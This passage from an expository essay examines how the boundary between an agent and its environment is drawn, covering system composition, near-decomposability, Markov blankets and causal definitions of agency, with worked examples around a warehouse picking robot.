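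The restated guarantee has other drawbacks. It compares the learned policy with the policy of f*, which may be worse than the optimal one, and it gives no information about the value of any particular state. The proofs are harder because they cannot use the fact that errors average to zero in each state separately. The conditions can be tested, since data can reveal overall averages, but a full test would cover every candidate and every policy that the candidates could produce. Jiang left the case where the conditions hold only approximately to later work.

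Jiang does not ask theorists to give up boundary-dependent analysis. Such analysis makes stronger assumptions, which make theorems easier to prove, and the theorems hold for any boundary that satisfies those assumptions. But these guarantees do not measure the learner alone, since in the smallest example the drop from 0.5 to −0.5 came entirely from the description.

### When the agent itself moves the line

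Jiang redraws the boundary for a robot that stays the same. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, proposes that the distinction between actions and observations can also change as an agent learns to control and understand its environment better. For example, an untrained planning program might send voltages to the elbow and observe the resulting angle. Once it can reliably bring the elbow to any angle, a researcher could reasonably count the angle as an action, in line with the control rule. Gupta uses such shifts to define what it means for an agent to build knowledge and to relate reinforcement learning to planning.

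If the list of actions changes during training, the value functions change with it. A function that gives the value of each voltage has no entry for "elbow to 40 degrees", so a researcher cannot directly compare values from before and after the change, but can still compare how many bottles the robot picks in an hour.

Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, think the theory should pay more attention to how agent and environment fit together. They argue that the usual assumption, that the state contains everything relevant to the future, implies a clean line between agent and environment. Without such a state, an agent may do better to rearrange its surroundings first. The picking robot could spend a minute turning the bottles so that their labels face the camera. This earns no reward at the time, and an ordinary learning algorithm might discover only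 by luck that it helps. Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that such behaviour may well increase reward in the end, but they want a separate principle to drive it, which they call coherence, a "resonant coupling" between the agent and its environment.

Their starting point is a common formula in which a value is the product of features, which describe how the environment appears, and weights, which express what the agent values:

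Q = φ · w

They place the features φ outside the agent and the weights w inside it. Citing Jiang, they add that this division can be made in different places, since φ could be the raw image, a partly processed version, or the whole state the agent has constructed. They then propose using complex numbers, which have an angle, or phase, as well as a size. A feature of size 3 and a weight of size 2 with the same phase have a product of 6. If their phases are 60 degrees apart, the product has a real part of 3 and an imaginary part of about 5.2. The real part is the value the agent tries to increase, and the imaginary part represents its confusion. By turning the bottles, the robot would bring the phases closer together and raise the real part without any new reward.

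Harutyunyan and colleagues apply this to Otto's notebook. An address can be a feature in the notebook or a weight in his memory, and they hold that it contributes to coherence in the same way in either case. They write that the formula erases the boundary between agent and environment in the limit where features and weights match completely. That conclusion is too strong, because two factors can be equal and still come from different places, and someone has to decide which quantities are features and which are weights before checking whether they match. The proposal is also a sketch, with no algorithm or experiment. But it does distinguish how well an agent and its environment fit together from where the boundary between them is. For example, a robot that turns the labels towards its camera improves the fit without moving the boundary.

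## How parts combine into larger systems

A control engineer may put only the motor controller inside the boundary, while a buyer includes the arm, the server and everything between them. Both can be right, so there should be a way to describe the whole from descriptions of its parts. Composition does this by connecting the outputs of some systems to the inputs of others so that the result is also a system.

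### Series, parallel and feedback

*The steady states of coupled dynamical systems compose according to matrix arithmetic* (Spivak, 2015) gives exact formulas for combining systems that change in steps. In a combination of two systems, the first has state x₁, a rule f₁ for its next state, and a rule g₁ for its output, and the second has x₂, f₂, and g₂.

In series, the output of the first system is the input of the second, as when a camera sends its images to the planning program. If u is the input from outside, then

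next state = ( f₁(x₁, u), f₂(x₂, g₁(x₁)) )

output = g₂(x₂)

In parallel, the systems run side by side with separate inputs, like two robots at separate bins:

next state = ( f₁(x₁, u₁), f₂(x₂, u₂) )

output = ( g₁(x₁), g₂(x₂) )

In feedback, one output of a system returns to one of its own inputs. Write g_back for the output that returns and g_out for the one that leaves:

next state = f(x, u, g_back(x))

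output = g_out(x)

An engineer can connect two systems, such as the motor controller and the arm, in a loop by first placing them in parallel and then feeding each one's output to the other.

In all three cases, the combined system's next state depends only on its present state and the outside inputs. Its update rule therefore has the same form as those of its parts, and the same formulas can connect it to further systems.

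The feedback formula works because the output depends only on the state. Suppose instead that a device outputs the opposite of its present input, 1 for 0 and 0 for 1. Connecting its output to its input would require a signal equal to its own opposite. If the output appears one step late, the contradiction disappears and the signal alternates between 0 and 1.

The formulas also assume that all the parts move at the same moment. In *Synchronous composition*, Tripakis (2019) calls this moving in "lock-step" and defines a composite system as a set of subsystems together with rules for how they interact. These rules can make a large difference. In the earlier example of a thermostat and a heated room, the relay moved first at each step and the temperature cycled between 18.5 and 21.5 °C. In lock-step, the room responds to the relay's previous position, and the same starting point gives

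(on, 20.0) → (on, 21.5) → (off, 23.0) → (off, 21.5) → (off, 20.0) → (off, 18.5) → (on, 17.0) → (on, 18.5) → (on, 20.0)

The temperature now varies by six degrees instead of three, although the parts and connections are the same. A list of parts and connections therefore doesn't fully describe the system. A thermometer could show which timing rule fits a particular room.

### The picking robot at three levels

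After connecting two parts, an engineer can hide the signals between them by leaving those signals out of the combined system's interface. The table shows three stages in building the picking robot's system.

| Whole | Parts | Signals hidden inside | Signals that still cross the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered arm | Motor controller; arm with its motors and sensors | Voltages, joint angles | Paths in, position reports out, forces between gripper and bottle |
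| Robot | Powered arm; camera; planning program | Paths, position reports, images | Instructions and light in, reports to the server out, forces between gripper and bottle |
| Order-picking system | Robot; language model on its server | Instructions, reports to the server | Orders and light in, forces between gripper and bottle |

The whole in each row is a part in the next. The powered arm is at once a system with its own state and update rule, a subsystem of the robot, and part of the planning program's environment. Hiding the voltages from the interface changes only the description. They are still present in the wires, and a technician looking for a fault may want to see them again.

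### Who controls each action

Lock-step execution suits circuits with a common clock, but programs often run at their own pace and exchange occasional messages. Lynch and Tuttle (1988) designed a formalism for such components in *An Introduction to Input/Output Automata*. Each component has input actions, which its environment performs; output actions, which it performs and other components can observe; and internal actions, which it performs unobserved. When one component performs an output action, every component that has this action as an input changes state in the same step, and the others do nothing.

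In Lynch and Tuttle's formalism, at most one component may control any action. If the planning program and a human supervisor could both perform "start the arm", they could not be composed until someone gave the two commands different names.

In Lynch and Tuttle's model, no component can block an input. The motor controller cannot prevent the planning program from sending a path that is too fast, so its designer has to decide how the controller responds. It might slow the path down or return an error message. The model also allows a specification that requires correct behaviour only if the environment behaves correctly.

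In this formalism, the signals between two components remain available to other components after the two are combined. Suppose the language model sends its instruction both to the planning program and to a program that keeps a log. If combining the language model with the planning program automatically hid the instruction, the log could no longer receive it, and the final system would depend on the order in which the components were combined. Lynch and Tuttle avoid this by making hiding a separate operation, which an engineer can apply after connecting every receiver.

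The basic formalism treats all change as a series of separate events. In *Hybrid I/O Automata*, Lynch, Segala and Vaandrager mention extensions to real time, probabilities, and hybrid systems, which combine separate events with continuous change, as a robot arm does.

### Diagrams inside diagrams

Another formalism comes from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies composition in general. In *Algebras of Open Dynamical Systems on the Operad of Wiring Diagrams*, Vagner, Spivak and Lerman (2014) treat a box as an interface, which is a list of input and output ports, each with a type such as a number or an angle. A wiring diagram puts boxes inside a larger box and connects ports of the same type. The diagram contains no equations, so an engineer can put different systems into the same boxes.

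Their example is two tanks of salt water, which hold 30 and 20 gallons. Pipes carry water between the tanks at fixed rates, and more salt water arrives from outside. The rule for each tank refers only to the salt in that tank and the salt flowing in. The wiring then determines where the inflow comes from. If Q₁ and Q₂ are the ounces of salt in the tanks, the combined rules are

rate of change of Q₁ = −0.1 Q₁ + 0.075 Q₂ + 1.5

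rate of change of Q₂ = 0.1 Q₁ − 0.2 Q₂ + 3

The terms 0.075 Q₂ in the first line and 0.1 Q₁ in the second come from the pipes between the tanks. Both rates of change are zero when the tanks hold 42 and 36 ounces.

The outer box lets an engineer put one diagram inside another. The engineer draws the smaller diagram inside its box in the larger one, joins the wires that meet at the edge of that box, and erases the box. Vagner and colleagues prove that when there are several layers, erasing the boxes in any order gives the same result. If the outermost box has no ports, the whole system is closed.

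In the table above, the motor controller is grouped with the arm. A software manager might instead group it with the planning program, since both are programs. The parts and wires are the same under either grouping, so the whole system behaves identically. Observing the system from outside therefore can't reveal which grouping is right. Any reason to prefer one has to come from something else, such as which parts interact most strongly or which company supplies them.

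Every wire in these diagrams has a direction. *Operadic Modeling of Dynamical Systems* (2021) also defines undirected wiring diagrams, which suit components like Willems's resistor.

### One bit from two gates

A whole can have abilities that none of its parts has. A NOR gate is a small circuit that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 0. If its output appears one step after its inputs, the gate has no lasting memory, because each output depends only on the inputs one step earlier.

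Now take two such gates, with outputs Q and P, and connect the output of each to an input of the other. Each gate also has an outside input, R for "reset" and S for "set":

Q(t+1) = NOR( R(t), P(t) )

P(t+1) = NOR( S(t), Q(t) )

| Step | S | R | Q | P | Next Q | Next P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
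| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both outside inputs are 0 at steps 1 and 4, but Q stays at 0 in the first case and at 1 in the second. The pair has stored one bit, which records whether the last signal was "set" or "reset". Engineers call this circuit a latch. The memory depends on the loop. If someone cuts the wire from P and holds the input it fed at 0, Q is always the opposite of what R was one step earlier.

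The latch works only if the components connected to it supply suitable inputs. In this model, if S and R are both 1 and then return to 0 together, Q and P alternate forever between both being 0 and both being 1. A real circuit usually settles into one of its two stable states, but which one depends on tiny differences in gate speed.

The latch's memory follows from its wiring and the rule for a NOR gate. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) says that a complex whole is more than the sum of its parts only in the practical sense that even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction may find it hard to work out what the whole will do.

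### Two stable parts that grow together

Composition can also destroy a property that every part has. Suppose two units each halve their own state at every step and add 0.8 times the other's state:

a(t+1) = 0.5 a(t) + 0.8 b(t)

b(t+1) = 0.5 b(t) + 0.8 a(t)

Either unit alone, with no input from the other, would go from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 and fade away. Together they run like this:

| Step | a | b | a + b | a − b |
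|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.8 | 1.69 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 1.085 | 1.112 | 2.197 | −0.027 |

Adding the two equations shows that the sum is multiplied by 1.3 at each step, and subtracting them shows that the difference is multiplied by −0.3. The difference therefore shrinks toward zero, while the sum keeps growing unless it starts at exactly zero. After 20 steps, the sum is about 190 times its starting value. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker howls for a similar reason.

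### Rooms and cubicles

In many large systems, the parts form groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. Simon calls such systems nearly decomposable. *The Architecture of Complexity* gives the example of a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms let a little through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles.

For example, suppose two rooms have two cubicles each. At every step, each cubicle's temperature moves 40% of the way towards that of the other cubicle in its room, and 1% of the way towards that of the cubicle on the other side of the wall. The table gives temperatures in °C.

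| Step | Room 1, cubicle A | Room 1, cubicle B | Room 2, cubicle A | Room 2, cubicle B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 | 18.0 | 20.0 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 16.2 | 16.1 |
| 100 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| 300 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 |

Within three steps each room has an almost even temperature, close to the 22 or 16 degrees it would have reached alone. The difference between the rooms takes hundreds of steps to disappear. Simon's general result is that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Here, each room's long-run behavior depends on the other room only through its average temperature. After the first few steps, one thermometer in each room is therefore enough to predict the later temperatures.

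This explains why an engineer can often ignore the inside of a subsystem. If the motor controller settles the joints within a fraction of a second, a program that plans several seconds ahead needs only the position the arm reached, not the voltages along the way. But weak links still matter in the long run. If the wall had not leaked a little heat, the rooms would have stayed at 22 and 16 degrees.

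Simon notes that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but many systems in nature are. For example, the strong bonds within molecules typically have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 10 for hydrogen bonds between molecules. Consumer spending is an exception because it has strong links to most other parts of an economy. How weak the links between parts must be for a system to count as nearly decomposable depends on how good an approximation someone wants, so it remains open whether weak coupling makes a boundary objective.

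### Two watchmakers

Simon also uses a parable to explain why so many systems are built from subsystems. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of 1,000 parts each, and telephone calls keep interrupting them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora first makes stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and then joins ten larger units into a watch. When a call interrupts Hora, he loses only his work on the current unit.

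Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 each time either of them adds a part. The expected number of steps needed to add n parts in a row without interruption is

(0.99⁻ⁿ − 1) / 0.01

For Tempus, n is 1,000 and the answer is about 2.3 million steps. For Hora, n is 10 and the answer is about 10.6 steps per unit. Each of Hora's watches takes 111 units (100 small, 10 larger and the watch itself), or about 1,170 steps. Working nonstop at one step a minute, Hora would finish a watch in about 20 hours and Tempus in more than four years.

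Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long as Hora. Simon estimated 4,000 because he counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts. Five is roughly the average number lost when a call interrupts a unit, but nine out of ten attempts succeed and use all ten parts.

If nobody ever telephoned, Tempus would be slightly faster, needing 1,000 steps to Hora's 1,110. Hora's method is faster only when the chance of interruption is above about 1 in 5,000. The parable therefore supports the claim that, where unfinished things tend to fall apart, complex things with stable intermediate stages will appear much sooner than those without. Simon applies this to evolution, where no watchmaker is needed because random combinations that happen to be stable survive. He warns that the model's assumptions are unrealistic and its numbers should not be taken seriously.

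The watchmaker parable is about how things get built. It does not show that a system assembled from modules is nearly decomposable, meaning that its modules interact only weakly in operation. The gears in Hora's finished watch could be as tightly coupled as those in Tempus's.

### Which guarantees carry over

Simon imagines a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Finding the combination by trial and error would take about fifty billion billion attempts on average, or about 500 if each dial clicked at its correct setting. Testing a system part by part can save effort in the same way, but only if what is true of the parts remains true of the whole.

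Some guarantees about the parts always carry over to the whole system. If every part has a finite number of states, so does the whole, which has at most the product of the parts' state counts. Lynch and Tuttle prove that one component's share of any run of a composed system is a run that the component could have had in some environment. So if a component never does something in any environment, it won't do it as part of a larger system either. In one of their examples, a sweet machine dispenses a Sky Bar only straight after a customer has pressed button 1, whoever the customer is. Likewise, if a motor controller never commands more than 90 degrees a second under any inputs, it will not do so in a new warehouse, though the joint itself might still turn faster if a forklift hits it.

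A machine can satisfy such rules by doing nothing, as Lynch and Tuttle show with one that never dispenses anything. A useful machine must also respond eventually. That depends on its surroundings, because the machine needs a chance to act and customers who wait. Its state records only the last button pressed, so a customer who always presses 1 and then immediately 2 may never get the Sky Bar that button 1 selects.

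A system may fail to do what someone wants even when every part meets its specification. In another of Lynch and Tuttle's examples, pressing button 2 on a machine should produce either a Heath bar or an Almond Joy. A machine that always dispenses an Almond Joy meets this specification, but if a customer keeps pressing button 2 until a Heath bar comes out, the two will go on for ever. Neither violates its specification, so only checking them together would reveal the problem.

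The steady states of a combined system, in which nothing changes while the input stays the same, can be calculated from those of its parts. To count them for two systems in series, Spivak takes each possible signal between the systems, multiplies the number of steady states in which the first sends that signal by the number the second has when it receives it, and adds up the results. This is matrix multiplication, and Spivak gives corresponding rules for parallel and feedback connections. But the count does not show whether a system will return to a steady state after a disturbance. The two growing units, for example, have a steady state at zero but move away from it after almost any small disturbance.

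Stability therefore needs its own check, particularly in loops. *Compositional Small-Gain and Small-Phase Stability Analysis* (Ponomarev, 2026) considers linear systems, in which doubling every input and starting state doubles every output. Connecting stable linear parts in series or parallel always gives a stable system. Connecting them in a feedback loop is certain to give one if their gains multiply to less than 1. A part's gain is the most it can amplify a steady oscillation. Each of the two growing units has a gain of 1.6, since a constant input of 1 from its neighbour would bring it to 1.6. The product is 2.56, so the pair fails the test. If the units added only 0.4 times each other's state, each gain would be 0.8, the product would be 0.64, and every disturbance would fade.

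A loop can fail the test and still be stable. If one unit subtracted 0.8 times the other's state instead of adding it, the product would still be 2.56, but the pair would spiral back to zero. Ponomarev therefore adds a second test based on the timing of signals around the loop. For larger systems, the method checks the innermost loops first and estimates the gain of each before moving outward. The estimate matters because even a stable loop could make a larger one unstable. For example, two parts with gains of 0.8 can form a stable loop that amplifies outside signals by a factor of up to 2.2.

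Without linearity, even a one-way connection can be dangerous. Mironchenko (2024) gives an example in *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory*:

rate of change of x₁ = −x₁ + x₂ x₁²

rate of change of x₂ = −x₂

Each part fades to zero when it has no input, and x₁ has no effect on x₂. But if both start at 2, x₁ becomes infinite after about 0.35 units of time, before x₂ has faded enough to prevent it. To rule this out, each part must be stable in isolation and its state must also stay within a limit that depends on the size of its inputs, apart from a fading effect of where it started. A loop of two such parts is stable if their gains satisfy a condition like Ponomarev's. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) likewise requires the mathematical certificate for each subsystem to include a term for the influence of its neighbours.

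A check of this kind may fail as a system grows. *Compositional Construction of Control Barrier Functions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2020) warns that conditions on gains can fail as the number of subsystems increases. Suppose that at each step, each of several identical units halves its own state and adds 0.1 times the state of every other unit. The sum of their states is multiplied by 0.9 at each step with five units but by 1.1 with seven, although every unit still passes the same test on its own.

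## Whether some boundaries are more natural than others

When the rooms of a building leak little heat to each other, an engineer has a good reason to treat each room as a separate part. Several writers have tried to turn such reasons into a test that determines a boundary without anyone having to choose one. If such a test worked, the claim that the facts do not single out a boundary would be false.

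### Two Martians at a meeting

McCarthy and Hayes knew that their definition of "can" depends on how someone divides the world into parts. They imagined two Martians watching people in a room. One describes the scene as a set of people, while the other groups all the heads into one part and all the bodies into another.

Both Martians could predict the scene perfectly, but they would disagree about what its parts can do. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the first Martian will say that Alice can raise her own hand but has no direct control over Bob's. The second Martian's division of the scene has a part called Heads instead of a part for Alice. Heads can raise both Alice's hand and Bob's because its outputs include the nerve signals to both bodies.

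McCarthy and Hayes think the first Martian has the better case. Alice's head interacts more closely with her body than with Bob's head. The two heads will stop interacting when the meeting ends, but each will go on interacting with its own body. Simon had used weak links to explain why some divisions make good approximations. McCarthy and Hayes go further and argue that weak links can make one division objectively right.

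### How rarely a system splits

McCarthy and Hayes's argument relies on counting. Each state of a closed system can be written in a cell of a table, where the row gives the state of one part, B, and the column gives the state of another part, C. Any system can be described this way if each part may send the other a signal that reports its whole state. In some systems the parts need fewer signals, because several states of one part have the same effect on the other. McCarthy and Hayes claimed, without working out the numbers, that only a few systems can be divided so that the parts need few signals.

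The numbers are easy to work out for a system with four states, w, x, y and z.

| | C = 0 | C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| B = 0 | w | x |
| B = 1 | y | z |

An update rule gives a next state for each of the four states, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible rules. How many fit this table depends on which signals the parts may exchange.

| Signals allowed | Possible rules for B | Possible rules for C | Rules for the whole system |
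|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| From B to C only | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Both ways | 16 | 16 | 256 |

A part that is either 0 or 1 and receives no signals has four possible rules: stay as it is, switch, always go to 0, or always go to 1. A part that receives the other part's state has 16 possible rules, because its rule must give one of two results for each of the four combinations of their states.

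So only one rule in 16 splits without signals in this table, and the proportion falls quickly as systems grow. A system with 100 states in a ten-by-ten table has 10²⁰⁰ possible rules, of which 10²⁰ split without signals. There are fewer than 10¹⁵⁸ ways to write the states into the table, so fewer than one rule in 10²² splits without signals in even one of them.

McCarthy and Hayes are therefore right that such divisions are rare. They infer that a system with one such division is very unlikely to have another, except for versions that only rename the states. They conclude that the everyday division into people and things almost certainly has a "unique, objective and usually preferred status".

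"Unique" is the weakest part of this conclusion. If B and C both switch at every step, w alternates with z, and x with y. Exchanging x and z in the table puts w and z in one row and x and y in the other, so B never changes and only C switches, although the system does exactly what it did before. The four states fit into the table in three different ways, and of the 16 rules that split without signals in one of them, half also do so in the other two.

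In large systems drawn at random, a second division is presumably much rarer. But the world is not random, and its regularities can allow other divisions. In the earlier example of two units that fade alone but grow together, the units constantly exchange signals, while the sum and the difference of their states do not affect each other. By the first Martian's argument, the sum and the difference are the better parts, though neither can be physically removed. McCarthy and Hayes mention a creature that divides matter into waves of different lengths instead of objects, but they do not explain how the Martian would persuade it.

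A part that sends few signals can still have a large effect. The emergency stop in the warehouse sends only two, "run" and "stop", but it determines whether the robot moves at all. If we judged separateness by counting signals, the emergency stop would be one of the most separate parts of the robot, but a safety inspector would not see it that way.

Weak coupling gives an objective reason to prefer people to Heads and Bodies, because how much crosses a given cut is a fact. But it often supports several cuts at once. In the warehouse, little information passes between the server and the planning program, and not much more between the planning program and the motor controller. An engineer who wants to know how many parts the robot has must still decide how weak the coupling between two things must be for them to count as separate parts.

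### What a Markov blanket is

A different proposal concerns which variables the influence passes through, however much of it there is. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes what is inside statistically independent of what is outside. *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* writes μ for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the blanket, and defines it by the formula

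p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) × p(μ | b)

Someone who knows the state of a system's Markov blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking outside. The paper's examples are a brain, whose blanket consists of sensory receptors and muscles, and a bacillus, whose blanket consists of its membrane and the filaments that move it.

A short chain of variables can have more than one blanket. Suppose that a bottle is equally likely to lie on the left or the right of a bin. The camera image shows its side correctly nine times in ten, the plan matches the image nine times in ten, and the arm follows the plan nine times in ten:

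bottle → image → plan → arm

| What someone knows | Chance that the arm goes right |
|---|---|
| Bottle on the right | 0.756 |
| Bottle on the left | 0.244 |
| Bottle on the right, image shows right | 0.82 |
| Bottle on the left, image shows right | 0.82 |
| Image shows right, plan is right | 0.90 |
| Image shows left, plan is right | 0.90 |

Once someone knows the image, the bottle's true position makes no difference to their prediction, so the image is a blanket, with the plan and the arm inside it and the bottle outside. Once they know the plan, the image makes no difference either, so the plan is also a blanket, with only the arm inside. Both satisfy the formula exactly, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them.

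The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in the 1980s as a tool for reasoning about diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) defines the blanket of a variable as its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. In the paper's example, a burglar or a cat may cause movement in a house, and either movement or a power surge can set off an alarm. The blanket of "movement" is the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the surge. The surge is included because, once someone knows that the alarm rang, learning that there was no surge makes movement more likely.

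The same procedure finds a blanket for any set of variables that someone chooses as the inside. The second Martian's Heads also have a blanket, which includes the nerves in everyone's necks. Finding a blanket therefore cannot settle the dispute between the Martians.

### Contour lines and rivers

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have given Markov blankets a much larger role in the free energy principle, a theory that living things persist by minimising a quantity that, roughly, limits how surprising their sensory inputs can be. *Multiscale integration*, a paper in this tradition, describes a Markov blanket as the "existential boundary" that sets a thing apart from everything else, and identifies a cell's blanket with its outer membrane. If that is right, researchers could use statistics to discover where a thing really ends.

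Bruineberg and colleagues argue that this confuses two ideas. A "Pearl blanket" is a feature of someone's model that shows which variables matter for estimating another. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a physical boundary in the world. They compare the difference to that between rivers on a map, which stand for something in the landscape, and contour lines, which do not. The mathematics supports Pearl blankets, but treating a blanket as a physical boundary requires further premises about how the model relates to the world.

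They trace the confusion to a simulation that Friston published in 2013. Particles moved through a thick fluid under short-range forces, and a third of them could not exert electrochemical forces on the others. Once the particles had formed a blob, Friston recorded which particles affected which others electrochemically and chose the eight most densely connected as the inside. He then used the recipe to find their blanket. In a picture of the blob, the blanket surrounds the eight particles like a cell membrane.

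That picture is less impressive than it looks, because the forces act only at short range, so the particles that directly affect the inside must lie next to it. Bruineberg and colleagues also point out that Friston's table of connections left out the simulation's Newtonian forces, and that a different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have produced a very different table. Friston's choice of eight particles for the inside also matters, because a larger inside would have a different blanket.

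Their example of a knee reflex is more damaging. A doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, neurons in the spine fire, and the leg kicks. The patient's brain can also make those neurons fire. If the brain's command is on the inside, their firing is its effect and the hammer is another cause of that effect, so by the recipe the doctor's hammer is part of the patient's blanket.

The blanket's place depends on how finely someone has described the causal chain, which in turn depends on their data and their question. A defender could object that the model is too coarse. The hammer stretches a tendon, which sends a signal along a nerve, and adding these steps takes the hammer off the blanket. But the modeller can keep adding steps. Bruineberg and colleagues cite a philosopher's warning that the search for the cause closest to the brain leads to the chemicals at the nearest synapse.

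Some defenders of the free energy principle accept part of this. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* calls the boundaries of a Markov blanket "essentially relative and variable" and describes organisms as blankets within blankets almost without end. *The fetus/infant*, a study of mother and child as one developing system, gives cells, organs and whole organisms their own blankets. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, welcome the distinction between a useful description and a real boundary but think it is a matter of degree.

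Another published reply to Bruineberg and colleagues argues that nobody should expect a general theory of agents to supply a single boundary. It adds that a theory may need extra assumptions to find a boundary, but that these are not necessarily arbitrary. Both points are reasonable. A neuroscientist who studies vision has good reason to place a blanket at the retina, and a doctor who studies reflexes has equally good reason to place one in the spine. But accepting these points means giving up the hope that blankets would remove the need to choose. The boundaries the reply defends follow from a well-chosen question, and people who call boundaries conventional can accept those.

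### A mouse on the ice

Markov blankets are defined by patterns of probability, and different causes can produce the same pattern. If every arrow in the chain from bottle to image to plan to arm were reversed, each variable would still be independent of the more distant ones given its neighbours. Intervening would show which way the causes run, because covering the lens changes the plan, but changing the plan doesn't change the image already taken. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) criticises blanket theory for obscuring this difference between observing and intervening. It argues that anything that wants to know the effects of its own actions must represent its own boundary, and that this puts the blanket "in the eye of the beholder".

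*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently, and uses interventions to look for such systems. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it goes where it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

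0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it chooses left, the chance is only 0.30. The experimenters can change the best choice by changing the floor or the usual place of the cheese.

| Chance of going where it chose | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
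| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |

In the last row, the floor is so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side opposite the one it chose, so it does best by choosing left to reach the right. A mouse that switches its choice in the second and third rows is adapting to the effects of its actions. It needs a chance to learn about each change, so the experimenters run many trials under the new conditions before they record its choice. If they moved the cheese for a single trial without warning, they could conclude nothing from the mouse's failure to adapt.

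Kenton and colleagues also test what the mouse is adapting for by cutting links. They first make the cheese independent of where the mouse lands. The mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Next, they restore that link and make the landing place independent of the mouse's choice. The mouse then stops adjusting even to where the cheese usually is, because its choice no longer has any effect. From these results, their method labels the choice a decision and the cheese the goal.

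The method provably recovers the correct labels under strong assumptions. Every agent must make the best possible choice in every situation and break ties in a fixed order, which real mice don't do consistently. The experimenters must also be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way they like. Under weaker assumptions, the method still finds the decisions but may also mislabel other things as decisions.

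The definition gives a boundary that few people would have drawn when it is applied to machines. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn it on whenever the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say much the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning. Suppose a technician crosses two wires in the picking robot, so that the command for a firm grip produces a soft one. If the planning program no longer learns, it will keep sending the wrong command, but a new round of training would correct it. The agent then includes the training process, which may have run in another building the year before.

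The labels also depend on which variables the experimenters include. If they record the mouse's choice and its landing place but not the cheese, the method labels the landing place as the goal, because the mouse still adapts to the ice and nothing on their list comes after the landing place. If they also leave out the landing place, they find no agent. The researchers accept this, and in their summary of the work, a post also called *Discovering Agents*, they call a choice of variables a "frame" and say that decisions and goals make sense only within one.

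Even the number of agents can be disputed. In one kind of learning program, a "critic" predicts the reward for each action, and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose what to do. Kenton and colleagues' method finds two agents here, because the critic adapts to make its predictions accurate and the actor adapts to follow them. They think this corrects a mistake, because a diagram that showed only the critic as an agent would wrongly imply that the program was not trying to influence its reward. But a reader who commented on the post modelled a textbook version of the program as a single agent, with the critic's predictions as part of the actor's decision rule.

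The method also can't establish which parts belong to an agent. It identifies only the variable through which the agent acts and the variable the agent cares about. The results for the mouse would be the same whether or not someone counted the tail as part of the mouse.

### Cells that make their own edges

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde argue in *Defining Agency* that a real agent draws its own boundary. They contrast this with a "workplace" consisting of a desk, pen, paper, computer and lamp, held together only by their usefulness to the person who groups them. The parts of a clock do hold together, but someone still has to decide what belongs to it as a clock. They quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that people "accord" an identity to an artefact, while a living thing owns its identity.

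One of their arguments is that some systems must distinguish themselves, because otherwise there would be an infinite regress. If every system had a boundary only because an observer drew one, the observer, who is also a system, would need another observer to draw its boundary, and so on. This argument counts against the view that systems exist only in someone's mind, but not against Ackoff's milder view that the things are real and people choose only how to group them. On that view, an observer can draw a line around a robot without anyone first having drawn one around the observer.

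Their definition is more useful than the regress argument. It identifies an individual as a network of processes that meets two conditions:

1. Each process in the network depends on at least one other and makes at least one other possible.
2. Any of the processes would run down if it were isolated from the rest.

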